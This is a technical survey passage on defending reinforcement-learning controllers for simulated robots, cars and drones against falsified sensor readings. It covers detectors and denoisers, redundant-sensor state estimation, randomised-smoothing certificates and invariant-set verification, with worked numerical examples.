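Early crashes, which lower the total cost, make the DroneCircle figures hard to interpret too.

Without an attack, the penalty more than halved the return on DroneRun, from 1137 to 553. The reward in that task depends on speed, and exceeding a speed limit is one of the two ways to incur a cost, so some of the safety may come from flying more slowly. A drone that hardly does its task is also easy to keep safe, and the study excluded one penalised drone because its return was close to zero even without an attack.

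Each task has only one trained copy of each controller, so the large gap on CarCircle is more convincing than the smaller differences elsewhere in the table.

Another defence in the study was to corrupt the recordings, either by adding noise or by mixing in episodes of random behaviour. On DroneCircle this reduced the attack's effect in 14 of 15 tests, but it also made the recordings much less useful for teaching another controller the task. On DroneRun it sometimes made the attack up to 25 times more damaging.

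### Keeping a distance from the limit

The slower cars from the first section, trained on CarRun with a method called FOCOPS, did well without any hardening. Their return without an attack was between 721 and 794, compared with 853 for the ordinary car. They incurred no cost at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had their weights, but they were no longer safe at 0.20.

Suppose the balancing robot leans further forward to drive faster, and falls if it leans by 11 degrees. With a gain of 0.2, false readings within a budget of ε can increase its lean by as much as 2ε. If it normally leans by 5 degrees, it has a margin of 6 degrees and can withstand a budget of 3 degrees. If it drives more slowly and leans by only 1 degree, it can withstand a budget of 5 degrees, even though the controller is exactly as sensitive as before.

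On CarRun, a slower car lost 7 to 15 per cent of its return. The penalised drone lost much more on DroneRun, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. An engineer can create a margin like this without guessing the attacker's method, but sizing it requires knowing the worst displacement. A formula gave that displacement for the robot, but finding it for a real car would require a model of how the car responds.

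## Detecting and cleaning manipulated observations

A designer who doesn't want to retrain a good controller can instead put a program between the sensors and the policy to look for manipulated readings and repair them. The policy's weights stay the same, so the robot behaves as before whenever the program doesn't change the readings.

### How a detector recognises a false reading

A single false reading is hard to recognise because it is often a value that the plant could have produced. A sequence provides more evidence, as it did for the balancing robot that remembered its last reading and command. Some detectors therefore predict the next observation and raise an alarm if the actual one differs by more than a threshold. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) lists a 2017 variant by Lin and colleagues among earlier detectors. This variant compares the actions the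 controller would take in response to the predicted and actual observations, so a mismatch that does not affect the action causes no alarm.

Other detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. After training on normal observations only, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the input and the rebuilt version triggers the alarm.

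After an alarm, the controller has no reliable reading. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a 2024 survey, points out that skipping suspicious observations suits only tasks in which the controller need not act on every one. The balancing robot would fall if it skipped them, so it needs either a backup controller, which a later section covers, or a good estimate of the true reading, supplied by a program called a denoiser.

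### Detection and denoising on simulated robots

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) combined detection and denoising in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*. Their defence handles each observation in three steps.

1. The detector, an autoencoder with a memory of earlier observations, rebuilds the latest one.
2. If no reading differs from its rebuilt value by more than the threshold, the policy receives the original observation.
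3. Otherwise, a second network of the same design estimates the true observation, and the policy receives the estimate.

Xiong and colleagues trained the detector and the denoiser on recordings of the finished controller under normal conditions, with 10 million observations for each of the three smaller robots and 20 million for each of the two larger ones. At 100 observations a second, a real robot would take about 28 hours to collect 10 million. The detector learned from these recordings alone. For the denoiser, they applied two attacks to the recorded observations and trained the network to recover the originals. One attack changes the action as much as possible, and the other follows a value estimate. They also added the smoothness penalty from the previous section, but used it to adjust the denoiser instead of the policy.

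The robot never has to run under attack during training, which is an advantage over ATLA if training takes place on a machine that could break. The designer doesn't need equations for the plant but still has to guess a budget and choose the attacks used to train the denoiser. The detector's threshold also depends on known attacks, because Xiong and colleagues tuned it until the detector missed almost none of them.

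They tested the defence on five MuJoCo robots, each with one controller trained by PPO and one by TD3, another common algorithm. The four test attacks were the two from training, a learned adversary, and an attack that plans a harmful sequence of actions and searches for readings that make the controller take them. The table gives the lowest average return under any of the four attacks when the attacker did not know about the defence.

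| Robot (budget) | PPO, no defence | PPO, defended | ATLA | TD3, no defence | TD3, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 217 | 2615 | 1761 | 267 | 2219 |
| Walker2d (0.1) | −38 | 1393 | 1430 | 187 | 4005 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 274 | 3765 | 4617 | 1017 | 8174 |
| Ant (0.15) | −351 | 1042 | 3765 | −893 | 2137 |
| Humanoid (0.15) | 396 | 1695 | 2719 | 420 | 4042 |

The defence helped every controller, and the controllers kept 91 to 100 per cent of their return when there was no attack. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the defence is comparable to ATLA because its worst result was better than ATLA's in five of ten comparisons. However, four of those five involve TD3 controllers, while ATLA trains its controllers with PPO. Among the PPO controllers, the defence beat ATLA only on Hopper and did much worse on Ant.

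Xiong and colleagues also prove that the loss under attack is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error. The proof builds on Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues, whose bound is usually too loose to be useful. The experiments measured the denoiser's average error, not its largest, so the result does not guarantee any particular return.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who knows about the defence can attack all of its parts together. To test this, Xiong and colleagues attacked the denoiser and the policy as one network, adding a term to the calculation meant to keep the detector from raising an alarm. They also trained new adversaries against the defended controllers.

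The largest reported loss from an adaptive attack was 28 per cent, for the Ant controlled by TD3. This loss is relative to the ordinary version of the same attack, under which the defended Ant earned a return of 3516. The adaptive attack therefore left a return of about 2530, 56 per cent below the 5804 the Ant earned without an attack. Another adaptive attack on the same controller reduced the return by a smaller proportion, 17 per cent, but from 2137 to only about 1770.

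In 23 of the 40 combinations of controller and attack, the return was higher under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one, by up to 63 per cent. This casts doubt on the test, because an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the randomness in their two networks and the difficulty of fooling the detector and the policy at once. Both make an attack harder to find, but they do not show that none exists. An attacker can average out much of the randomness by repeating the calculation, and only has to keep the mismatch below the threshold, not minimise it.

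The formula for the extra term may be part of the problem. According to the main text, the attack reduces the difference between the false reading and the detector's reconstruction of it, the difference that triggers the alarm. The formula in the appendix instead increases the difference between the reconstruction and the true reading. Because the false reading is within ε of the true one, a large enough increase always triggers the alarm. If the experiments used the appendix formula, the extra term partly undermined the attack.

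The tests also used only one attack budget per robot and did not include PA-AD, the attack that had broken ATLA's Ant controller. The attacker struck only when the controller's value estimate was low, with settings chosen to keep attacks infrequent, so the tests provide little evidence about slow, steady manipulation. The results for adaptive attacks include changes in return but not how often the attacks escaped the detector.

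### Averaging several filters

If one filter misses an attack, another may catch it. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated car that chooses between changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. Three filters process each observation separately, and the policy receives the average of their outputs. The first filter adds a little random noise, the second is an autoencoder, and the third uses principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns in how the readings vary together.

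| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.6 | 0.03 | 11.9 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no defence | 5.9 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| Attack, one filter | 6.6–7.2 | 0.24–0.26 | 7.8–8.1 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.4 | 0.09 | 11.5 | 0.02 |

The average did far better than any single filter, probably because the filters' errors partly cancelled out. But Mohan and colleagues tested it only against the one-step gradient attack, the weakest attack that uses the policy's weights, and they calculated that attack for the policy without the filters. They did not test an adaptive attack, and they do not state the attacker's budget. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation, as Xiong and colleagues did with their denoiser. The noise filter also passes on the attacker's change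 in full, so a third of that change enters the average.

The filters are easy to add because they don't require retraining the policy or equations for the plant. However, the published results do not show whether they would stop an informed attacker.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Sensors are noisy and predictions are imperfect, so a detector has to tolerate some mismatch between them. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. In a fast control loop, even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms. At 100 decisions a second, a rate of 0.1 per cent produces one false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 8,640 a day. To have only one a day, the detector could raise a false alarm no more than once in 8.64 million decisions.

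How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. The least accurate of Xiong and colleagues' detectors was right 95 per cent of the time without an attack, which would mean five false alarms a second at 100 observations a second. Their controllers could tolerate false alarms because each one only replaced the observation with a similar one. If each alarm stopped the machine, the same detector would make it unusable.

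A higher threshold gives the attacker room, and in a closed loop small undetected errors can accumulate. Suppose a detector predicts the balancing robot's next reading and raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong by more than 0.05 degrees. As described earlier, a false offset that grows by a tenth at each step causes no mismatch at all. The threshold allows the attacker to add another 0.05 degrees each time, so the offset d can follow

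d′ = 1.1d + 0.05.

If the robot starts upright with the gentle gain of 0.2, its true lean passes 11 degrees at step 34, about a third of a second later, and it falls. The readings never show a lean of more than half a degree. A detector that is ten times stricter delays the fall only until step 57.

A detector is much more useful on a plant that returns to its resting position by itself. If a is 0.9, the next offset d′ is at most 0.9d + 0.05, so the offset never exceeds 0.5 degrees. The detector therefore limits the attacker to a budget of ten times the detection threshold, and with a gain of 0.5 the plant moves by at most 0.42 degrees. But this bound relies on the detector having an accurate model for its predictions.

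Some detectors add up the mismatches over time, so that many small ones eventually raise an alarm. This would catch an attacker who uses the full 0.05 degrees at every step, but not one who adds a tiny offset once and then lets it grow.

No detector can distinguish an attack from normal operation unless the attack changes which sequences of observations occur or how probable they are. If it changes neither, even the best detector can only guess, as Franzmeyer and colleagues explain.

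They tested how much damage an attacker can do while staying hidden from a detector that accumulates evidence over time and raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of normal episodes. The simulated HalfCheetah's return was 2595 without an attack. An ordinary attack reduced it to −1644, but the detector caught the attack in every episode. An attack designed to avoid detection reduced the return to −241 and was never caught. Avoiding detection therefore limited the damage, as it also did on Hopper, but the attack still ruined the controller's performance. The detector would also raise false alarms often in practice. Episodes lasted 300 steps, so at 100 decisions a second there would be a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

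### Recovering the true state from redundant sensors

With enough sensors, a controller can sometimes calculate the true state even though some of the readings are false. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is possible for linear plants. Their model is

x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + e,

where x is the state, u the known command and y the list of sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe the plant and its sensors. The attacker's false additions e are zero for honest sensors and can have any size for corrupted ones. The attacker may corrupt up to s sensors, and the controller does not know which.

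A state is observable if the readings over several steps are enough to calculate it. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the controller can recover the state despite any s corrupted sensors if and only if the state stays observable after removing any 2s sensors.

The number is 2s because an attacker who controls s sensors can make two states indistinguishable if their readings differ on only 2s sensors. Those 2s sensors can be split into two halves. If the plant is in the first state, an attacker who controls one half can make it report the second state's readings. If the plant is in the second state, an attacker who controls the other half can make it report the first state's readings. Both cases produce the same full set of readings, so no calculation can tell which state is the true one.

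With five sensors, tolerating two corrupted ones requires the state to be observable from any single sensor, since removing 2s = 4 sensors leaves only one. A balancing robot whose state is only its lean meets this condition if all five sensors measure the lean. The controller can then use the median reading. At least three sensors are uncorrupted, so the median is either an uncorrupted reading or lies between two of them. If uncorrupted sensors are accurate to 0.1 degrees, the median is too, however large the false readings are. By the displacement formula, the gentle controller's lean then stays within 0.2 degrees. If three sensors are corrupted, the attacker controls the majority and the guarantee no longer holds.

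A system with five sensors cannot always tolerate attacks on two of them. Suppose a car on a straight track has three position sensors and two speed sensors. To tolerate two corrupted sensors, the system must be able to recover the car's position and speed after any four sensors are removed. The one left may be a speed sensor, which shows how far the car has moved but not where it started. The car therefore tolerates only one corrupted sensor, since removing any two leaves at least one position sensor, whose successive readings also reveal the speed.

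No linear plant can tolerate corruption of half its sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a plant with randomly chosen matrices will almost surely come as close to this limit as possible, but engineered plants are not random. Fawzi and colleagues also model an electric power network with 35 sensors, only one of which measures a generator's rotor angle directly. The state is not observable without that sensor, so if an attacker can reach it, the network cannot be guaranteed to tolerate even one corrupted sensor. Their simulations assumed that this sensor was safe from attack.

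Finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore solved an easier optimisation problem, which can fail in some cases that the exact search would solve. On the power network, this method recovered the state in all 200 simulations when up to four sensors were corrupted, and in over 90 per cent when up to 12 were. The corrupted sensors were chosen at random, so results could be worse if an attacker chose them deliberately. Checking the condition itself can mean examining every subset of sensors, and the number of subsets grows from 32 for five sensors to about 34 billion for 35.

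This defence needs no training and no guess about the attacker's method. It also works with a neural policy, because the calculation uses the commands regardless of how the controller chose them. If the assumptions hold, the policy receives the true state once enough readings have arrived, and the attack has no further effect.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The plant must be linear, with known matrices and noiseless sensors, and the attacker must attack the same set of sensors throughout. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses noisy sensors. Walking robots are far from linear, and an error in the model can make a sensor that isn't under attack look corrupted.

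The method depends just as much on the hardware. It needs most sensor readings to be untampered, so it cannot correct the attacks on simulated robots in the earlier sections, which change every reading a little. It suits attackers like the GPS spoofer, who falsify only a few sensors. The sensors also have to be independent. If all five send their readings over the same network link, an attacker who takes over the link can corrupt them all at once.

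## Certifying a minimum return by adding noise

The guarantee from redundant sensors fails once the attacker controls half of them. Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, still gives a guarantee when the attacker can change every reading. The designer adds random noise to each observation before the policy receives it, runs many episodes without an attacker, and uses the results to calculate a minimum performance that holds under any attack within a total budget. The calculation doesn't require the network's weights or equations for the plant.

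### How noise limits an attacker

Suppose each reading gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.2, and an attacker raises one reading by 0.2. The policy receives a value that the noise alone could easily have produced. The attack only makes some values more likely and others less likely, so runs without an attacker already show how the controller performs on those values. This limits how much worse the controller can perform under attack.

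Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a limit for whole episodes. Their total budget B is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the attacker's changes, over every reading and every step. The attacker may spread the budget evenly or save it for a critical moment. If an episode with noise but no attacker succeeds with probability at least p, then under every attack within the budget it succeeds with probability at least

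Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Success can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as a return above 100 or a robot still standing.

If a controller succeeds in 99 per cent of noisy runs with σ = 0.2, it is guaranteed to succeed in at least about 91 per cent of them against an adversary with a budget of 0.2. The budget divided by σ is 1, and subtracting this from Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 gives Φ(1.33) ≈ 0.91.

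| Total budget B | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Nobody can improve this bound without using facts about the plant, because Kumar and colleagues construct a task that attains it. The task has one step, and the controller succeeds if the noise in the first reading is below 0.465, which happens 99 per cent of the time. If the attacker adds 0.2 to the reading, the noise must be below 0.265, which happens 91 per cent of the time.

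### An attacker who reacts during the episode

An attacker who targets an image classifier chooses one change before seeing the noise. The change therefore shifts the centre of the noisy image's bell-shaped distribution without altering its shape, and the standard proof relies on this.

In a control loop, the controller's actions reveal something about the noise added to its readings. An attacker could leave the first reading alone, watch the motor command, and use the whole attack budget on the second reading only if the command suggests that the noise pushed the first one up. The two noisy readings together then no longer follow a bell curve with a new centre, so the standard proof doesn't apply.

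Kumar and colleagues show that reacting in this way can't lower the worst-case guarantee. Their argument has three steps.

1. An attacker who makes random choices does no better than one who always makes the most damaging of those choices, so it is enough to consider attackers who follow a fixed rule.
2. Start at the end of the episode and hold fixed everything that happened before the last two changes. Gaussian noise is the same in all directions, so only the combined size of these two changes affects the worst case. The attacker can therefore move the budget for the last change to the step before it.
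3. Repeat this until the whole budget is in the first reading. The attacker has seen no reactions at that point, so the standard proof applies.

The argument covers all plants on which the controller succeeds with probability p. In the worst of them, a single false early reading decides the outcome, but the first reading isn't necessarily the best target on a real robot.

### From one outcome to an average return

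To certify an average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula many times. In Cartpole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the controller earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up, for up to 200 steps. The average return is therefore the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each of the 200 steps, and the formula gives a lower bound for each probability.

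The probabilities are estimates from a limited number of runs, so each needs a safety margin. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and chose the margins so that all 200 estimates hold simultaneously with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the pole stayed up for the full 200 steps in every run, the guaranteed average would be about 197 steps for a budget equal to σ, 175 for 2σ and 112 for 3σ.

They tested four tasks, training each controller with noise as well as running it with noise.

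| Task | Observation | Episode length | Training time | Time for 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 readings | Up to 200 steps | 0.3 hours | Up to 0.6 hours |
| Mountain Car | 2 readings | Up to 999 steps | 0.6 hours | Up to 2.5 hours |
| Pong, one round | Image | About 100 steps | 11 hours | Up to 1.3 hours |
| Freeway | Image | 250 steps | 14 hours | 3.8 hours |

On Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed average return under any attack within a total budget was higher than an ordinary controller's average return under one actual attack with the same budget. This is an advantage over the heuristic defences, but the guarantee covers only attacks that falsify each observation when it arrives, not later in the controller's memory.

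An attack on the noisy controllers did much less damage than the certificate allows. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was too conservative or the attack too weak. The attacker has to plan for the average effect of the noise, while the controller responds to one particular draw.

### Certifying one action at a time

Other certificates cover single decisions. CARRL (Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning), by Lütjens, Everett and How, is for controllers that estimate the value of each action. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method calculates how low each estimate could fall if the true state were anywhere within the budget around the reading, and picks the action with the highest minimum. For example, if the estimate for steering left is 10 but could fall as low as 2, and the estimate for braking is 8 but could fall no lower than 7, the car brakes.

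CARRL adds no noise, but its calculation suits only tasks with few readings. CARRL also certifies the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong even without an attacker.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP* (Certifying Robust Policies), use noise to certify that an action will not change. At each step, their controller adds many different noise samples to the reading, averages the resulting value estimates, and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible estimate is 0 and the highest is 1. No change to the readings with a Euclidean size below

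r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can alter the choice. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, the certified radius r is 0.042. More noise increases the factor σ/2 but also tends to bring the two averages closer together, so the best amount depends on the task. In Freeway, controllers with a suitable hardening method kept gaining robustness up to σ = 1, whereas most Pong controllers needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

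Wu and colleagues certified nine training methods this way. Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty, calculated by relaxation, gave the largest radii in Pong. RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, did best in Freeway. The radius in Pong rose and fell as the ball moved back and forth, so a designer could use it to find the moments that need more protection.

If the attacker's budget at each step is below the smallest radius in an episode, no action changes, and in a plant without randomness the return stays the same. For larger budgets, Wu and colleagues list the actions an attacker could cause at each step, follow every resulting path, and take the lowest return as the bound. For some Freeway controllers, this bound equalled the return under an actual attack, so it could not have been higher. In Pong, it was above zero only for small attacks and little noise. The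 number of paths can grow exponentially, and the method requires a plant without randomness.

CROP also certifies the median return from noisy runs of the whole episode, using essentially the same formula as Kumar and colleagues. For a total attack budget of σ, the median is guaranteed to be at least the return that 16 per cent of runs without an attacker fall below. For a budget of 3σ, about one run in 740 falls below the guaranteed return, so the guarantee depends on the very worst runs.

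### Reweighting the recorded episodes

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, certify a lower bound on the average return by solving an optimisation problem. An attack makes bad episodes more common and good ones rarer. The attack budget and the amount of noise limit how far the attacker can shift these probabilities, and the method searches for the permitted shift that gives the lowest average return. It uses 1,000 noisy episodes to choose two parameters of the bound and another 10,000 to calculate the bound, which holds with 99 per cent confidence.

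Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than Kumar and colleagues on Cartpole and Freeway, especially at larger budgets. They explain that checking the return against a set of thresholds loses information.

With unlimited runs and enough thresholds, however, no valid method that uses only the returns could do better than the formula of Kumar and colleagues. For example, if a task's return depends only on the noise in the first reading and falls steadily as that noise rises, a single change to this reading lowers the probability of passing each threshold by exactly the amount the formula allows. The improvement must therefore come from how the two methods handle a limited number of runs or thresholds. An engineer who uses either method should check that it accounts for the task's worst possible return, even if that return never came up in the runs.

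ReCePS also covers budgets in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all changes. For these budgets, it limits the attack using the total variation distance, as does the bound behind the smoothness penalty. The table compares the published bounds for the controller that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, with both σ and the total budget set to 0.2.

| Bound | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
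| Average return in CROP | 19% |
| ℓ1 bound in ReCePS | 61% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 91% |

The Euclidean size of an attack is never larger than its ℓ1 size, so the 91 per cent guarantee also covers every ℓ1 attack within the same budget. The ℓ1 bound therefore adds nothing here. (The calculation uses the distance that Li and colleagues prove. The formula printed in ReCePS gives a distance of 0.32 even without an attack, which is probably a misprint.)

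A more useful extension covers attacks on the controller's commands, such as the software exploits in the first section. At each step, the controller deliberately picks a bad action with a small probability, and the budget is the number of actions the attacker may replace. On Cartpole, raising this probability made the controller more robust to such attacks.

### Why long episodes exhaust the certificate

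Most benchmarks limit the attacker at each step, so comparing them with these certificates requires a conversion. If the attacker can change each of n readings by ε at each of T steps, the total budget is

B = ε√(nT).

The simulated Hopper has 11 readings at each step, an adversary can change each reading by up to 0.075, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The Euclidean norm of all the changes in an episode is therefore at most 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. The table assumes that the controller succeeds in 99 per cent of noisy runs at every noise level.

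| Steps under attack | Total budget | Guaranteed success with σ = 0.2 | σ needed to guarantee 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 86% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.5 | Almost 0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | Almost 0 | 3.4 |

Since the readings are normalised, a σ of 3.4 is more than three times their usual variation. With that much noise, the controller would get almost no information from the readings, so its success rate would be below 99 per cent.

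Part of the problem is that a total budget of 7.9 also permits attacks that the benchmark forbids, such as a change of 7.9 to one reading. The certificate also has to hold for plants in which one false reading ruins the rest of the episode. Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in the full game of Pong, which continues until one side scores 21 points. Their certificate for a single round was useful, but the one for the full game guaranteed less than an undefended controller achieved under attack.

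The rounds of Pong hardly affect one another. Suppose a game has 25 independent rounds, the controller wins 99 per cent of them, and the attacker spreads a total budget of 5σ evenly, which gives a budget of σ per round. The controller still wins about 23 rounds on average. But a certificate for the whole game, based on 10,000 runs, could not guarantee more than a 6 per cent chance of winning even one round.

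That last figure comes from the number of runs. If 10,000 runs all succeed, an engineer can conclude only that p is at least 0.9997, with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee then falls to 50 per cent at a budget of 3.4σ, however good the controller is. Doubling that budget would take nearly a trillion runs without a failure.

On the balancing robot, this certificate gives a weaker guarantee than the displacement formula. Suppose the attacker can falsify the lean by half a degree at each of 1,000 steps, a total budget of 15.8 degrees. With the gentle gain of 0.2 and added noise of 4 degrees, the lean has a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees and almost never reaches the 11 degrees at which the robot falls. All 10,000 runs would very probably succeed, yet the certificate would guarantee only a 30 per cent chance of staying upright. The displacement formula proves that the robot never leans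 by more than 1 degree without the added noise, but it requires the plant's equation.

### Training for risk aversion

An average can hide rare disasters, so Li and colleagues extended the ReCePS method in 2026 to a score that penalises them. For a return X, the score is

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βX)), with β below 0.

For β close to 0, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance of the return, so a more negative β makes the score more risk-averse. For example, a controller that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other has an average return of 9. With β = −0.2 its score is 7.5, which is worse than a steady return of 8.

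Li and colleagues assume that the attacker falsifies only the first observation. For the two norms in the experiments, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues makes this assumption unnecessary, because it limits the probability of every outcome under attacks throughout the episode.

Li and colleagues ran experiments on CartPole, a machine replacement problem and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. In each, they trained controllers with different values of β and compared their certified bounds. Controllers with some risk aversion generally had higher bounds than those trained for the average return, even when the bound was for the average return. In Lunar Lander, the bound rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

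The machine replacement problem suggests why. A machine wears down through ten levels, and a repair costs 2, or 5 at the last level. A controller that waits until level 7 to repair can miss a necessary repair if the attacker reports level 5. A more cautious controller that repairs from level 4 makes the same decision for both readings. An even more cautious one repeatedly repairs a nearly new machine, and these repairs cost more than they save.

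The pattern is plausible and appeared in all three tasks, but the comparison at large budgets is weak evidence. In Lunar Lander the noise was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1, which is 20σ. At that size, even 10,000 perfect runs guarantee almost nothing above the lowest return that the calculation treats as possible. Differences between controllers there probably reflect that assumption more than their robustness. (The printed algorithm also applies the exponential after every step instead of once at the end, which would calculate a different score.)

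### Conditions for relying on the certificate

The certificate applies to the controller with noise, so the engineer has to keep the noise on in use and accept any loss of performance. The proof assumes that the attacker may know all past noise but must choose each change to a reading before learning the noise that will be added to it. It does not cover an attacker who can predict the controller's random numbers or alter the readings after the noise is added.

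The designer has to choose a budget and an amount of noise, but doesn't have to guess how the attacker will choose the false readings. The runs must come from the real plant or a faithful simulator. If the controller succeeds in 99 per cent of simulated runs but only 95 per cent of real ones, the true guarantee at a budget equal to σ is 74 per cent instead of 91. Running 10,000 episodes of ten seconds on a real robot would take 28 hours, plus the time to reset it after each one.

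Because a high return does not guarantee safety, the engineer can define success as an episode in which the plant never breaks a safety limit. But a 91 per cent guarantee allows up to 9 unsafe episodes in 100. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent safe episodes at an attack budget equal to σ would take about 139,000 noisy runs without a violation.

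## Proving with a model that the loop stays in a safe set

To guarantee that a plant never breaks a safety limit, an engineer needs to know how the plant responds to commands. Control engineers write this knowledge as equations with a stated margin of error. They can then use the equations to prove that no permitted disturbance pushes the plant out of a safe set of states. When the controller is a learned neural network, the proof also needs a bound on what the network will do.

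### Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave. Let f(x, d) be the next state when the plant is in state x and the attacker adds d to the reading. A set M is invariant if

x in M and |d| ≤ ε together imply f(x, d) in M.

The condition covers only one step, but it keeps the next state in M, so the same condition applies at every later step. The engineer therefore doesn't need to consider sequences of false readings. The plant is safe if some invariant set contains its starting state and lies inside the safe set.

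Suppose the balancing robot carries a camera and must never lean by more than 1 degree, so the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The attacker can falsify the measured lean by up to 0.3 degrees. With a = 1.1, b = 1 and k = 0.2, the robot follows x′ = 0.9x − 0.2d. If the lean is at most r now, it is at most 0.9r + 0.06 at the next step, which is no more than r when r is at least 0.6. A robot that starts upright therefore never leans by more than 0.6 degrees, so the loop is safe. The displacement formula gives the same bound. The whole safe set is also invariant because 0.9 + 0.06 is less than 1, so the robot may start anywhere in it.

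With several state variables, a suitable set is harder to find. A lean of 0.9 degrees may be harmless while the robot is swinging back towards upright but not while it is falling, so the set has to take both lean and speed into account. Engineers often find its shape with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, much like an energy. Without an attacker, V is a Lyapunov function if

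V(0) = 0, and for every other state V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x).

The plant then settles at its resting state 0. Since V never rises, every set of the form V(x) ≤ c is also invariant.

For the balancing robot, V(x) = x² works because it shrinks to 81 per cent of its value at each step. Under attack, V is guaranteed to fall only while the lean exceeds 0.6 degrees. The robot may therefore never settle upright, but the sets with c of at least 0.36 remain invariant.

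### Bounding the network inside the loop

Several tools can take a range of inputs to a network and calculate a range that its output cannot leave. The convex relaxation behind the smoothness penalty is one of them. In a control loop, however, the output also changes the next input. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, combined these tools with an invariant set to cover the whole loop. Their model is

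x′ = Ax + Bu + B₁w + B₂δ, with readings y = Cx + Dw and commands u = π(y).

The attacker chooses w, which has a size limit at each step but may continue forever. Through D it falsifies the readings, and through B₁ it pushes the plant. The term δ is the error in the model, which may grow with the state and the command. The method looks for limits on the readings, commands and model error that meet three conditions:

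1. While the readings stay within their limit, the network's commands stay within theirs.
2. While the signals that drive the model error stay within their limit, the error stays within its own.
3. While the attack, the commands and the model error stay within their limits, the plant keeps the readings and the signals that drive the error within theirs.

If the plant starts at rest, no signal can be the first to exceed its limit, so all of them stay within their limits. For the third condition, Wang and colleagues sum the absolute values of the plant's response over time, as in the displacement formula.

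The proof needs one more step when the plant is unstable. If the balancing robot's lean is at most r, its command lies between −0.2(r + 0.3) and 0.2(r + 0.3). Bounding the plant and the controller separately gives a next lean of up to 1.1r + 0.2r + 0.06, and repeating the calculation makes this bound grow without limit. The bound ignores the fact that the command opposes the lean. Wang and colleagues therefore split the network into a linear part and a remainder. They combine the linear part with the plant, which makes it stable, and treat only the remainder as an independent push.

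Suppose a network controls the robot with the command −0.2y plus a remainder of at most 0.02y², where y is the lean reading in degrees. The lean is then at most 0.6 degrees plus ten times the largest remainder, and the reading can exceed the lean by up to 0.3 degrees. Without the remainder, readings would reach at most 0.9 degrees. The remainder on that range is at most 0.016, which raises the limit on the readings to 1.06 degrees. This wider range allows a larger remainder, so repeating the calculation raises the limit to 1.13, then 1.15, until it settles just below 1.18 degrees. This proves that the lean never exceeds 0.88 degrees.

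If the remainder can be twice as large, the limit on the lean passes 1 degree after two increases, and the search ends without a proof. There may still be no successful attack, because the calculation assumes the worst possible remainder at every step.

### Comparison with a Lipschitz bound and random simulation

An older method describes the whole network by a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. This can greatly overstate how much the output changes. Suppose the remainder rises to 0.01 at a reading of 0.02 degrees and stays there for all larger readings. The ratio is 0.5, so at a reading of 1 degree the older method allows for a remainder of 0.5, fifty times the true value. With that allowance it cannot prove anything about the balancing robot, while the direct bound limits the lean to 0.7 degrees.

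Wang and colleagues prove that their conditions hold whenever the older method succeeds. Their method also covers controllers that have no finite Lipschitz constant because their commands jump between fixed levels.

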